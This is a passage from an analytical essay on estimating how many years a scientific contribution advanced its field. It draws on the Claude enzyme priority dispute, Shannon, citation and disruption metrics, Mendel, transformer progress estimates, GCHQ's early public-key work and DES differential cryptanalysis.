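Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Mestre had not published his findings, but he had used Claude to help with code and manuscripts and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

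The first difficulty is saying exactly what was new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in one virus, and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic accepted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed that the repeated sequences and an additional protein of unknown function were new. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier.

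The dates of Mestre's work would be hard to find in the published literature. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he had consulted for filed a patent application that covered them among other reverse transcriptases. The rest of the evidence is in unpublished drafts, figures and messages, which the New York Times reviewed. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about the systems and that he and his colleagues had been discussing them with Mestre for years. An estimator who read only papers would have concluded that Anthropic had no rival, but interviewing three or four specialists would probably have revealed the other group.

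It is unclear whether Anthropic's finding was independent of Mestre's. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that the company took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. The paper's lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The scientists also gave the agents five example enzymes, and have not described their exact prompts. Mestre finds it striking that both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, although two teams studying these viruses might well choose the same public data.

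Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of how Claude noticed the pattern, but much weaker evidence of what it had learned in training or why its users directed it to these enzymes. A more informative test would be to repeat the search with the same prompts and a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts.

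The dispute makes little difference to how far Anthropic advanced the field. If Mestre's dates are right, his group already had the finding, and Anthropic only brought forward its publication, probably by a matter of months, since his group had a finished dissertation and a paper in draft. The estimate is the same whether or not Claude drew on his work, unless the estimator also assumes that Claude didn't exist. Mestre says the model completely changed how he does science, so without it his group might have taken longer.

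The question of copying matters much more when estimating what the Copenhagen group contributed. If Anthropic's finding was independent, biologists would have had the result by September 2026 without Mestre, but if it depended on his drafts, it isn't evidence of when others would have got there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. That work might provide another date if the core result is broad enough to include it.

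### When the search finds nobody

A thorough search may still turn up no rival. Forestalled groups seldom write up their unfinished work, journals rarely print near misses, and funders keep rejected applications confidential. How much an empty search should change the estimate depends on how likely it was to find a rival if there was one. Call that likelihood s, and let p be the probability, before searching, that a rival was within two years of the result. After a search that finds nobody, the probability becomes

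p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p is 50 per cent. If the search would find an existing rival 40 per cent of the time, finding nobody lowers the probability only to 38 per cent. If it would find one 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 17 per cent. The estimator can get a rough value for s by choosing several contributions whose unpublished rivals she already knows about and asking a colleague to run the same search on them.

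A field can also be ready for a discovery without a hidden rival being about to make it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. About 368 apples remain unpicked, although all of them were within reach. That proportion depends entirely on the number of men per apple, and scientists don't choose their questions blindly, but a field with more good questions than people to pursue them can also leave some untouched.

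The best evidence for a real singleton is that capable people had reason to look for the result, did not know that anyone had it, and still failed to find it. Information theory is a long-standing candidate. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) defined a measure of information and proved that a noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate below which suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley did the closest earlier work in the 1920s, but it had none of this general theory, and nobody seems to have come much closer in the next two decades.

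Shannon was also slow to publish. He had already used his measure of information in a classified report on cryptography in 1945, so other researchers had about three years to find the theory without knowing that he was ahead. If the rediscovery rate had been 50 per cent a year, the chance of nobody else finding it in that time would have been about 12 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, it would have been 51 per cent. The lack of a rediscovery in those three years is therefore evidence against many rivals being close behind, but it is consistent with a delay of about five years, the mean at a rate of 20 per cent.

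The main objection is that parts of the theory had several discoverers. For the common case of random background noise, the capacity of a channel is C = W log₂(1 + S/N), where W is the range of frequencies it carries, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Shannon acknowledged that Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and Herbert Sullivan had independently developed similar formulas. Rioul and Magossi, in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (2014), identify other engineers who published versions in 1948. Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published the same year, also contained a closely related measure of information.

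Without Shannon, the field would have had that formula at most a year later. The other derivations did not include his proof that coding could make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, and this proof gave later engineers a target to design codes for. Nobody has established when someone else would have proved it. Wiener and Tuller were interested in the right questions by 1948, so an estimate of several years' delay seems easier to defend than one of several decades.

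## What do citations, adoption dates and performance trends show?

When a search for rivals finds nobody, or people whose dates are uncertain, an estimator can use records that cover a whole field. Databases show who cited a paper, histories show when people began to use an idea, and benchmark results show how fast performance was improving. None of these gives a counterfactual delay directly, but adoption dates can put a limit on how much a field gained.

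### What a citation count measures

Citations measure how much later work refers to a paper. Suppose Hale's 2013 paper on the kidney test collects 100 citations a year from 2014 and has 1,000 by the end of 2023. Without her team, the group abroad would have published in 2017, and authors who needed a source for the test would have cited that group instead. At 100 citations a year from 2018, its paper would have had 600 by the end of 2023. Only the other 400 reflect the four years that Hale's team gained.

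Now suppose the group abroad was two months from finishing when it read Hale's paper and gave up. Her paper still has 1,000 citations, although the delay in the first case was 24 times as long. Only about 17 of those citations now reflect time that her team gained.

Real second discoverers receive many of the same citations. In the structural biology races described earlier, Hill and Stein found that the losing teams' papers received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners', even though later authors could have cited the winners alone. Without the winning papers, the losing ones would presumably have received more.

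Raw counts also depend on a paper's year and field. Ke, Gates and Barabási (2023), in *A network-based normalized impact measure reveals successful periods of scientific discovery*, found that a 1945 paper needed 17 citations in ten years to reach the top 5 per cent for its year, while a 2007 paper needed 65. They correct for these differences by dividing a paper's citations in each year by the average for papers cited alongside it. A cell biology paper that *Nature* published in 1985 had 449 citations after ten years, and a geoscience paper from the same year had 181. After the correction, the geoscience paper scored 30.7 and the cell biology paper 14.1. The corrected scores compare how much people used the two papers more fairly, but like raw counts, they don't measure how long either result would have taken to arrive without its authors.

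### Disruption and simultaneous discovery

The disruption index, which dates from 2017, is an attempt to identify papers that made earlier work obsolete. It sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (nᵢ), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (nⱼ), and those that cite only the references (nₖ). The index is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

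If 40 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both the new paper and its sources, and 50 cite only its sources, D is (40 − 10) / 100, or 0.3. D can reach 1 or −1 only if no later paper cites the sources alone. It is then 1 if none of the papers that cite the new paper also cite its sources, and −1 if all of them do.

The index can fail badly when two teams make the same discovery. Suppose later papers always cite both teams and never the older work. Each team's paper then scores 1. But if the second team adds one reference to the first team's paper, that paper becomes one of its sources, so every later paper counts toward nⱼ instead of nᵢ and the second team's score drops to −1.

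*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives a real example. On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the discovery of the same particle, the J/ψ meson. Their papers appeared in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters* and cited each other. Those two citations lowered the papers' scores from 0.085 and 0.80, among the highest few per cent, to −0.11 and −0.64, close to the bottom.

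In April 2026, Kim and her co-authors published a replacement measure in *Science Advances*. Their program takes random walks through the citation network, moving from each paper to one that it cites, and uses them to calculate two positions for every paper in an abstract space. The "past" position, p, lies near the work the paper drew on, and the "future" position, f, lies near the work that drew on it. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between p and f, so it is high when later research has moved away from the paper's sources. A single extra citation hardly changes the score.

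Both J/ψ papers are in the top 7 per cent on this measure. Kim told the University of Virginia, in *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*, that the papers on which the old and new measures disagreed most "turned out to be famous cases of simultaneous discovery". Among 23.7 million papers, ranking ten percentile points higher on the new measure was associated with 34 per cent higher odds of having won a Nobel Prize, after adjusting for citations. The old index was not clearly related to the prizes.

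The new measure is better at finding work that changed a field, but it doesn't estimate how much later the same advance would have come without that work. Both J/ψ papers deserve high scores because physics changed a great deal after November 1974, even though removing either team would not have delayed the discovery.

The method is more useful for finding rivals. Kim and colleagues paired physics papers from the same year whose future positions were closest to each other, then checked the 80 paired papers that had more than 300 citations. They classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one result over several papers. The other 34 had an independent twin. An estimator could use such a list to decide whom to interview, but it would omit any rival who was more than a year behind.

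### Removing a paper from the record

A text model that the University of Chicago described in 2018 comes closer to a counterfactual. Aaron Gerow, James Evans and their co-authors trained it on large collections of articles from physics, computational linguistics and other fields. The model tracks how the words scholars use about a topic change over time, and estimates how much each document contributed to the change. The researchers can then remove one document's contribution and calculate how the vocabulary would have developed without it.

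The model can detect influence that authors don't acknowledge. The researchers found that discoveries that crossed disciplines often affected the language of later papers more than their citations suggested. Scientists who stayed in one field tended to have more citations than their effect on the language would justify.

But the calculation removes one document and leaves the rest of the collection unchanged, which assumes that nobody would have reacted to its absence. If the researchers removed Hale's paper, the model could not add the paper that the group abroad would have written in 2017, because that group gave up and never wrote it. The simulated field might never get the test. The error is smaller when a rival did publish, since the rival's paper is still in the collection.

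The calculation also treats a change in language as an effect of the paper that used the words first. If a new microscope leads twenty laboratories to describe the same structure, the first to publish may get credit for a change that the microscope caused. The result measures how closely later writing followed a paper better than it estimates what would have happened without the paper.

### When a field can use the idea

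An early result gains a field nothing in practice until people can use it. Let T be the first year in which they could. If they take up the result as soon as possible, the gain in years of use is

max(T₀, T) − max(T₁, T)

where max means the later of the two dates. Suppose a mathematician publishes a method in 1950 that others would have found in 1980, but the method needs computers that nobody has until 1970. The counterfactual delay is 30 years and the gain in use is 10. If others would have found the method in 1965, the gain is zero.

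The formula is slightly too strict, because people can prepare while they wait. Hale's test and its rival would both have existed before the automated analyser went on sale in 2018, so the formula gives no gain. But in the example, hospitals still had the test a year sooner, which could happen if Hale's team had used the wait to run trials and train staff. There is a similar wait between many academic findings and the products based on them. For example, several years passed between the first papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its use in commercial chatbots.

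Mendel's work on heredity is the best-known case of a long delay between publication and adoption. His paper, published in 1866, reported that when he crossed peas with different traits, one trait vanished in the first generation and reappeared in about a quarter of the second. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes one on at random. If de Vries, Correns and Tschermak would have published their results in 1900 without him, Mendel was 34 years early, but his paper did not make genetics begin any sooner.

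To estimate what Mendel actually contributed, we need the date when people began using his work, which can be much later than the date when they could have. It is unclear whether biologists could have used his theory before 1900. In 1866 nobody had worked out how chromosomes behave when cells divide, so Mendel's factors had no known physical basis. Microscopists had filled in much of this by the 1890s, and a biologist who read the paper then might have started genetics several years sooner, but this did not happen.

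Historians also doubt that the three rediscoveries were independent. De Vries left Mendel out of his first short announcement and named him in a longer paper soon afterwards. Some historians suspect that he reached his explanation only after reading Mendel. Correns had taken notes on Mendel's paper in 1896, and wrote up his results within days of receiving de Vries's announcement. Some historians question whether Tschermak understood Mendel's theory at all in 1900.

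If these doubts are right and de Vries or Correns needed Mendel's paper to make sense of their counts, then 1900 is too early a date for T₀. Without Mendel, the theory would have come later, though probably not much later. In 1899 the English biologist William Bateson was already calling for experimenters to cross varieties and count the offspring, and several people had suitable plants in their gardens. Mendel's paper seems more likely to have advanced genetics by a few years than by none or by 34.

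### Papers that nobody noticed

A sleeping beauty is a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. The information scientist van Raan, who coined the term, described such papers by the length of the sleep, the average number of citations during it, and the number in the four years after it ended. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) combines the length and depth of the sleep in a single number, the beauty coefficient. The calculation uses a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year in between, the amount by which the actual citations fall below the line is divided by that year's citations, or by one if there were none, and the coefficient is the sum of the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next scores 90, and one whose citations rose steadily to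 20 scores zero.

The coefficient measures adoption lag, and a long lag doesn't show that the idea would have taken as long to appear without the paper. The University of Chicago cites a 1947 paper on graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, that remained obscure until interest in the material revived in the 1990s. Without the paper, the physicists who took up graphene might have had to do the calculations themselves, which would probably have taken far less than 50 years.

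Late citations can also have little to do with a paper's content. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) traces a physics paper that van Raan presented in 2004 as an extreme sleeping beauty. Researchers in marketing and management science have since cited it because they were studying sleeping beauties.

The date of awakening depends on who is citing the paper. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one beauty coefficient from citations in papers and another from those in patents. Across 852,919 papers, the two had a correlation of only 0.09. Inventors may have taken decades to use an idea that scientists took up at once, or the reverse, so an estimate needs a separate adoption date for each group.

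Awakened papers are also unrepresentative of neglected work. Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the chance of a paper waking from a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer. Most papers that go uncited for decades remain uncited, and they did not advance their field, however original they were.

### Years ahead of the trend

Some fields keep a record of performance, such as the range of aircraft or the accuracy of a diagnostic test. If performance was improving steadily, an estimator can express a sudden improvement as the number of years of ordinary progress it was worth:

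years ahead = (new value − value the trend predicted) / yearly progress

Suppose the efficiency of the best solar cells has been rising by 0.5 percentage points a year, and the trend predicts 20 per cent for 2015. If a laboratory reports a cell with 23 per cent efficiency that year, the cell is (23 − 20) / 0.5 = 6 years ahead of the trend.

When performance improves by a constant factor each year, the number of years a contribution advanced the field is log(gain) / log(yearly factor). If the cost of a process halves every two years and a new method immediately cuts it to an eighth, the gain equals three halvings, or six years of progress.

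The estimate depends heavily on the annual rate of improvement used as the divisor. If solar cells had improved by only 0.3 points a year over the previous three decades, an estimator using that rate would put the same cell ten years ahead. In a field that has barely improved, even a modest gain can come out as a 100-year advance.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this method to 37 technological trends. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) lists ten events that each put some measure more than 100 years ahead of where its previous rate of progress would have put it, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge in New York. The researchers looked for trends where somebody had suggested a jump, so the list is not a good guide to how common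 jumps are.

A large jump in performance may reveal little about how long the world would otherwise have waited for it. When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, its main span of 1,067 metres was almost twice as long as the previous record. By AI Impacts' method it was over a century early, yet the Golden Gate Bridge surpassed it in 1937 with a span of 1,280 metres. If the Golden Gate's engineers would have built the same bridge anyway, the world would have waited less than six years for a span as long as the George Washington's. Even that assumption needs checking, because Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, was also a consultant on the Golden Gate.

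### How far ahead was the transformer?

The most detailed use of the trend method in AI concerns the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the transformer was worth nearly two years of progress in algorithms.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" fitted an equation to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of text used to train it and its publication date, which stood in for the quality of the algorithms. By this estimate, the amount of computation (compute) needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When the equation also included a term for whether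 a model was a transformer, it implied that other designs needed 7.2 times as much compute to match transformers, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times. At one halving every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold reduction in compute takes about two years.

Ho and colleagues warned that their method was poorly suited to measuring single innovations and that experiments would measure them better. Later work has revised the estimates of both the jump and the underlying trend, so the two-year figure is now mainly of historical interest.

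Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticised the assumption that all models of the same date had equally good algorithms. The estimated rate of progress is too low if the laboratories with the best algorithms also trained the largest models, and too high if they trained smaller ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than his own paper estimated, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But he now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This guess covers improvements in data and the later stages of training as well as better algorithms.

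Experiments have changed the estimate of the jump. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated the advantage at 77 times for 2017 training runs and 352 times for 2023 ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes the transformer as an advance whose benefit depends on compute.

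These larger figures are extrapolated from experiments that, Epoch AI points out, are about five orders of magnitude smaller than the largest runs the study covers. Researchers have also spent far more effort on learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap.

Part of the trend may come from better training text rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tried, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together the improvements came to a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the rate that Ho and his co-authors found, though Patel and Han also worked with small models and may have missed gains that appear only in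 large ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that published rates that look alike can measure different things, since some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it. A contribution's jump can therefore be compared with the trend only if both are in the same units.

The choice of figures matters a great deal:

| Transformer's advantage | Yearly progress | Years ahead |
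|---|---|---|
| 7.2× (2024 estimate) | 2.7× (2024 estimate) | 2.0 |
| 7.2× (2024 estimate) | 10× (Ho's later guess) | 0.9 |
| 77× (experiments, 2017 compute) | 2.1× (all advances in the same study) | 5.9 |
| 77× (experiments, 2017 compute) | 1.23× (the same, without the transformer) | 21 |

The second row is the weakest, because Ho's guess describes recent progress of every kind, not the state of the field in 2017. The last two rows use the same jump from the same study. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all advances between 2012 and 2023 together saved a factor of 3,360, of which the transformer accounts for 352. The other advances saved a factor of only 9.5 in 11 years, or 1.23 a year. The transformer therefore looks much less exceptional when compared with a trend that includes it.

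### Why a lead over the trend is not a delay

A rival may have been almost as far ahead of the trend. If a second laboratory had a solar cell with 23 per cent efficiency ready in 2016, the Lyon laboratory was six years ahead of the trend but only one year ahead of its rival, so the counterfactual delay is one year. Large jumps may even make close rivals more likely, because the new material or instrument behind a jump often reaches several laboratories at once.

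The trend also consists of earlier contributions, many of them jumps. If one group set most of the past records, it produced much of the trend, so the predicted value doesn't show what the field would have achieved without that group. If a field normally stands still for five years and then makes five years' progress at once, a jump of that size is part of the usual pattern. The trend is most useful as a counterfactual when many people contribute to it and none accounts for much of it.

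A later trend can include the continuing effect of the contribution being measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same later improvement. The series gains about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers. Nothing new is invented between one model and the next, so the apparent yearly progress comes from the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which grows as training runs get bigger.

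That growing advantage also affects how long others would have taken to find the design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that nobody could have delayed the transformer's discovery for very long, because with today's compute even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM. If so, the properties that put the transformer furthest ahead of the trend also limit the counterfactual delay. Other researchers were also already working on similar designs. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, came from work on translation in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the Google paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that used attention and also didn't read one word at a time.

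The weak point in Forethought's argument is that it takes the growth of compute as given. Companies spent so much on larger training runs partly because transformers kept improving as they grew. If LSTMs had improved less with size, the companies might have bought fewer chips, and the advantage that would have made the transformer obvious would have taken longer to appear. A delay of one to three years seems more plausible than one of ten, but this is a judgement about what rival researchers would have done, which none of the figures in the table measures.

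## What can be learned from countries and laboratories that worked apart?

Google's rivals could read the transformer paper as soon as it appeared, so their later work doesn't show what they would have done without it. Occasionally, two groups work on the same problem while secrecy, war or politics keeps them from seeing each other's results. Each group works as it would have if the other had never existed, so an estimator can use the date the second group reached the result as T₀ for the first.

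### How contact distorts the comparison

The replication lag is the time between one group's result and the first equivalent result from another group. If the groups are isolated, it equals the counterfactual delay. If they are in contact, the estimator has to correct for what the second group did when it learned of the first group's success:

counterfactual delay = replication lag + time the second group saved − time it lost

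Suppose the group abroad had read Hale's 2013 paper on the kidney test, switched to the protein she measured, and finished in 2014. The replication lag would be one year. Without her paper, the group would have finished in 2017, so the counterfactual delay is still four years, and reading the paper saved the group three. Suppose instead that the group gave up when it read the paper, returned to the problem when hospitals wanted a cheaper test, and finished in 2022. The lag would be nine years, five of which the group lost by stopping. If it never returned, there would be no lag to measure.

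Espionage makes the correction especially difficult. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States tested one in July 1945. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design closely. Historians often guess that spying saved a year or two, which would make the delay without it five or six years. Even that may be too short, because the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to make a small research programme a national priority, and without the American bomb Soviet physicists would perhaps not have had the money.

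### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

People used to have to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography, which banks and online shops now depend on, removes this need. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University made the idea public in 1976. In December 1997, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, began publishing internal papers that showed its mathematicians had found it earlier. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented it in parallel.

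In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of secret keys in the 1960s, but nobody looked for a way to do without them because it seemed obviously impossible. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, and subtract the noise afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, although the callers had shared no secret. Ellis realised that encryption might also work without a shared key if the recipient took part in it. He proved this was possible in theory and reported it in January 1970, but he had no practical method.

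In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973, Cocks described a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product N to the sender. The sender turns a message C into the remainder left when Cᴺ is divided by N. Someone who knows P and Q can easily reverse this, but nobody has found a practical way to do it knowing only N. On 4 April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the method now called RSA, which uses Cᵉ, where the recipient can choose e. Cocks's version is the special case in which e equals N, and engineers could have built on either, so the two can reasonably be treated as the same result.

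The date of a third component, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, is less certain. Two people agree publicly on a number x and a large prime. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when xᵃ is divided by the prime, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Both can then calculate the remainder for xᵃᵇ and use it as a key, but an eavesdropper can't feasibly calculate it. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a different scheme, in which a message passes between the two people three times while each adds and then removes a layer of encryption. Even so, accounts of GCHQ's work often say that Malcolm Williamson discovered the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974.

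The first written GCHQ version of the exchange is in Williamson (1976), *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls that Hellman explained the exchange to him one morning in May 1976, and that they added it to their paper before sending it off. The journal received that manuscript (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) on 3 June. By August, GCHQ was no longer isolated, because Ellis had written a classified response to an earlier Diffie–Hellman paper in July, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

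Ellis says Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it down. This is plausible, since Williamson apologises in his note for its delay and explains that he had come to doubt the whole theory. However, no earlier document dates the idea, so an estimator shouldn't count the exchange as a two-year lead for GCHQ.

| Component | GCHQ | Open research | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 (Merkle), May 1975 (Diffie) | About 4¾ to 5⅓ years |
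| Method based on factoring (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 in writing, possibly earlier | May 1976 | None in writing |
| Digital signatures | No known discovery before 1976 | May 1975 | None |

Ellis took part in the work, and GCHQ gained prestige from its early dates, so outside evidence is useful. Bomgardner cites an NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976 that refers to Williamson's 1974 paper. GCHQ therefore did not fabricate that paper in 1997. The memorandum also supports the dates of Ellis's and Cocks's work, because Williamson's paper builds on that work and cites them both.

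GCHQ's lead shrank from one component to the next. The agency took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. Researchers working in the open took less than two years to get from Diffie's idea to RSA, probably because many more people could work on a published problem. Saying that GCHQ was five years ahead would be accurate for the idea but not for the technology as a whole.

GCHQ's lead did not advance public research, because the agency kept its results secret. The lead doesn't seem to have helped the agency much by 1976 either. Williamson was still estimating that an ordinary minicomputer would need about five minutes for one exchange, and he thought the theory needed more work. The comparison is useful evidence of how long capable people outside GCHQ took to make the same discoveries without help.

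The GCHQ case doesn't directly give the counterfactual delay for Diffie and Hellman, because nobody knows when GCHQ would have published if the two had never existed. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, is a better source for T₀. Merkle (2002) says in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)* that he found a way to share a key over an open line in 1974, while wondering how to restore security to a computer after a break-in. One person sends the other a large number of puzzles, each containing a key. The other solves one at random and signals which it was in a way that only the sender can interpret. An eavesdropper must solve about half of the puzzles to find the right one. Diffie estimated that with a million puzzles, each main step would take the two people about a minute, and the eavesdropper would need about a year.

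Merkle's lecturer did not understand his proposal, and in October 1975 a journal rejected his paper after a referee called it outside the mainstream of cryptography. The paper appeared in April 1978. If it had appeared on the same date without Diffie and Hellman's work, the public would have had the idea a little under two years later than it did. The delay could have been longer, because Merkle found people who appreciated his work only after he saw an early draft by Diffie and Hellman. The estimate also covers only the idea, since Merkle's puzzles were much less secure than Diffie and Hellman's key exchange.

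Both Ellis and Merkle progressed quickly once they suspected the problem had a solution. Ellis says his proof took a few minutes. Merkle worked out the puzzle scheme within days of realising that he couldn't prove the problem insoluble. If GCHQ had announced in 1970 only that encryption without a shared secret was possible, the replication lag for outsiders might have been months instead of five years.

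The two groups ended up with somewhat different fields. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that GCHQ's mathematicians never thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Diffie had been looking for a way to sign electronic documents, and found signatures and public-key encryption together. Schneier attributes the difference to the needs of a military organisation. He also claims that the British didn't see their discovery as a way to manage keys, but Ellis's account contradicts this.

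### How much can one gap show?

A single gap is weak evidence of how long such discoveries usually take. If the rediscovery rate is constant and one isolated group succeeds five years after another, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average delay is 1.7 to 97 years. It is this wide because five years could be an unusually long wait for an easy discovery or an unusually short one for a very hard discovery. Merkle and Diffie found the idea of public-key cryptography within about a year of each other, which suggests that the rate had become fairly high by the mid-1970s.

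The known cases are also a biased sample. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal an old secret only when keeping it no longer has any benefit, which is most likely after outsiders have found it too. A discovery that GCHQ made in 1970 and nobody else has made since would probably still be secret. Published comparisons therefore omit the longest gaps, which makes their average gap too short.

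### Sixteen years to publish a known attack

Another secret from the same period lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that the design team knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

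The attacker arranges for pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way to be encrypted with the same key, then compares the results. DES combines parts of the message with parts of the key k using an operation, ⊕, that gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. If a and b are the corresponding parts of two messages, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two results without knowing the key. DES then scrambles the bits with lookup tables. Some input differences lead to a particular output difference unusually often. In one table, one input difference gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible outputs would give 2. By following the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher, the attacker can recover parts of the key.

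The IBM team that designed the DES cipher knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's tables to make this attack as hard as possible. After talks with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because the attack would also work against many other ciphers. According to Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to break a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method that year. Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in another attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon afterwards. Outside researchers therefore partly rediscovered the method about 14 years after IBM knew of it, and published it after about 16.

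Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, mention that IBM kept the method secret for 18 years. That count runs until Coppersmith told them about it, so using it as the replication lag would overstate the lag by about two years. The dates also suggest that without Biham and Shamir, the basic method would have been delayed very little, because Murphy had published it, though its extension to full DES might have been delayed much longer.

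Coppersmith was describing his own team's work 20 years later, but the cipher's design supports his account. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker against differential cryptanalysis. A team that didn't know of the attack would have been very unlikely to choose such a resistant design. This is good evidence that IBM knew of the attack before DES became a standard in 1977, though it can't confirm the year 1974.

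The two sides were only partly isolated, because outsiders could study DES, the cipher IBM had designed using its secret knowledge. That may have lengthened the gap, since DES was the obvious cipher to study and its designers had made it especially hard to attack in this way. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL, a weaker cipher, prompted the first version of their attack. If IBM had not known about the attack and had produced a more vulnerable DES, outsiders might have noticed the weakness years earlier.

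The long gap may also reflect how few outsiders were working on the problem. In the 1970s, anyone planning a computer network had a reason to care about sharing keys, but few people outside intelligence agencies specialised in breaking modern ciphers. The rediscovery rate can therefore vary greatly even within one field and decade.

### Science during the First World War

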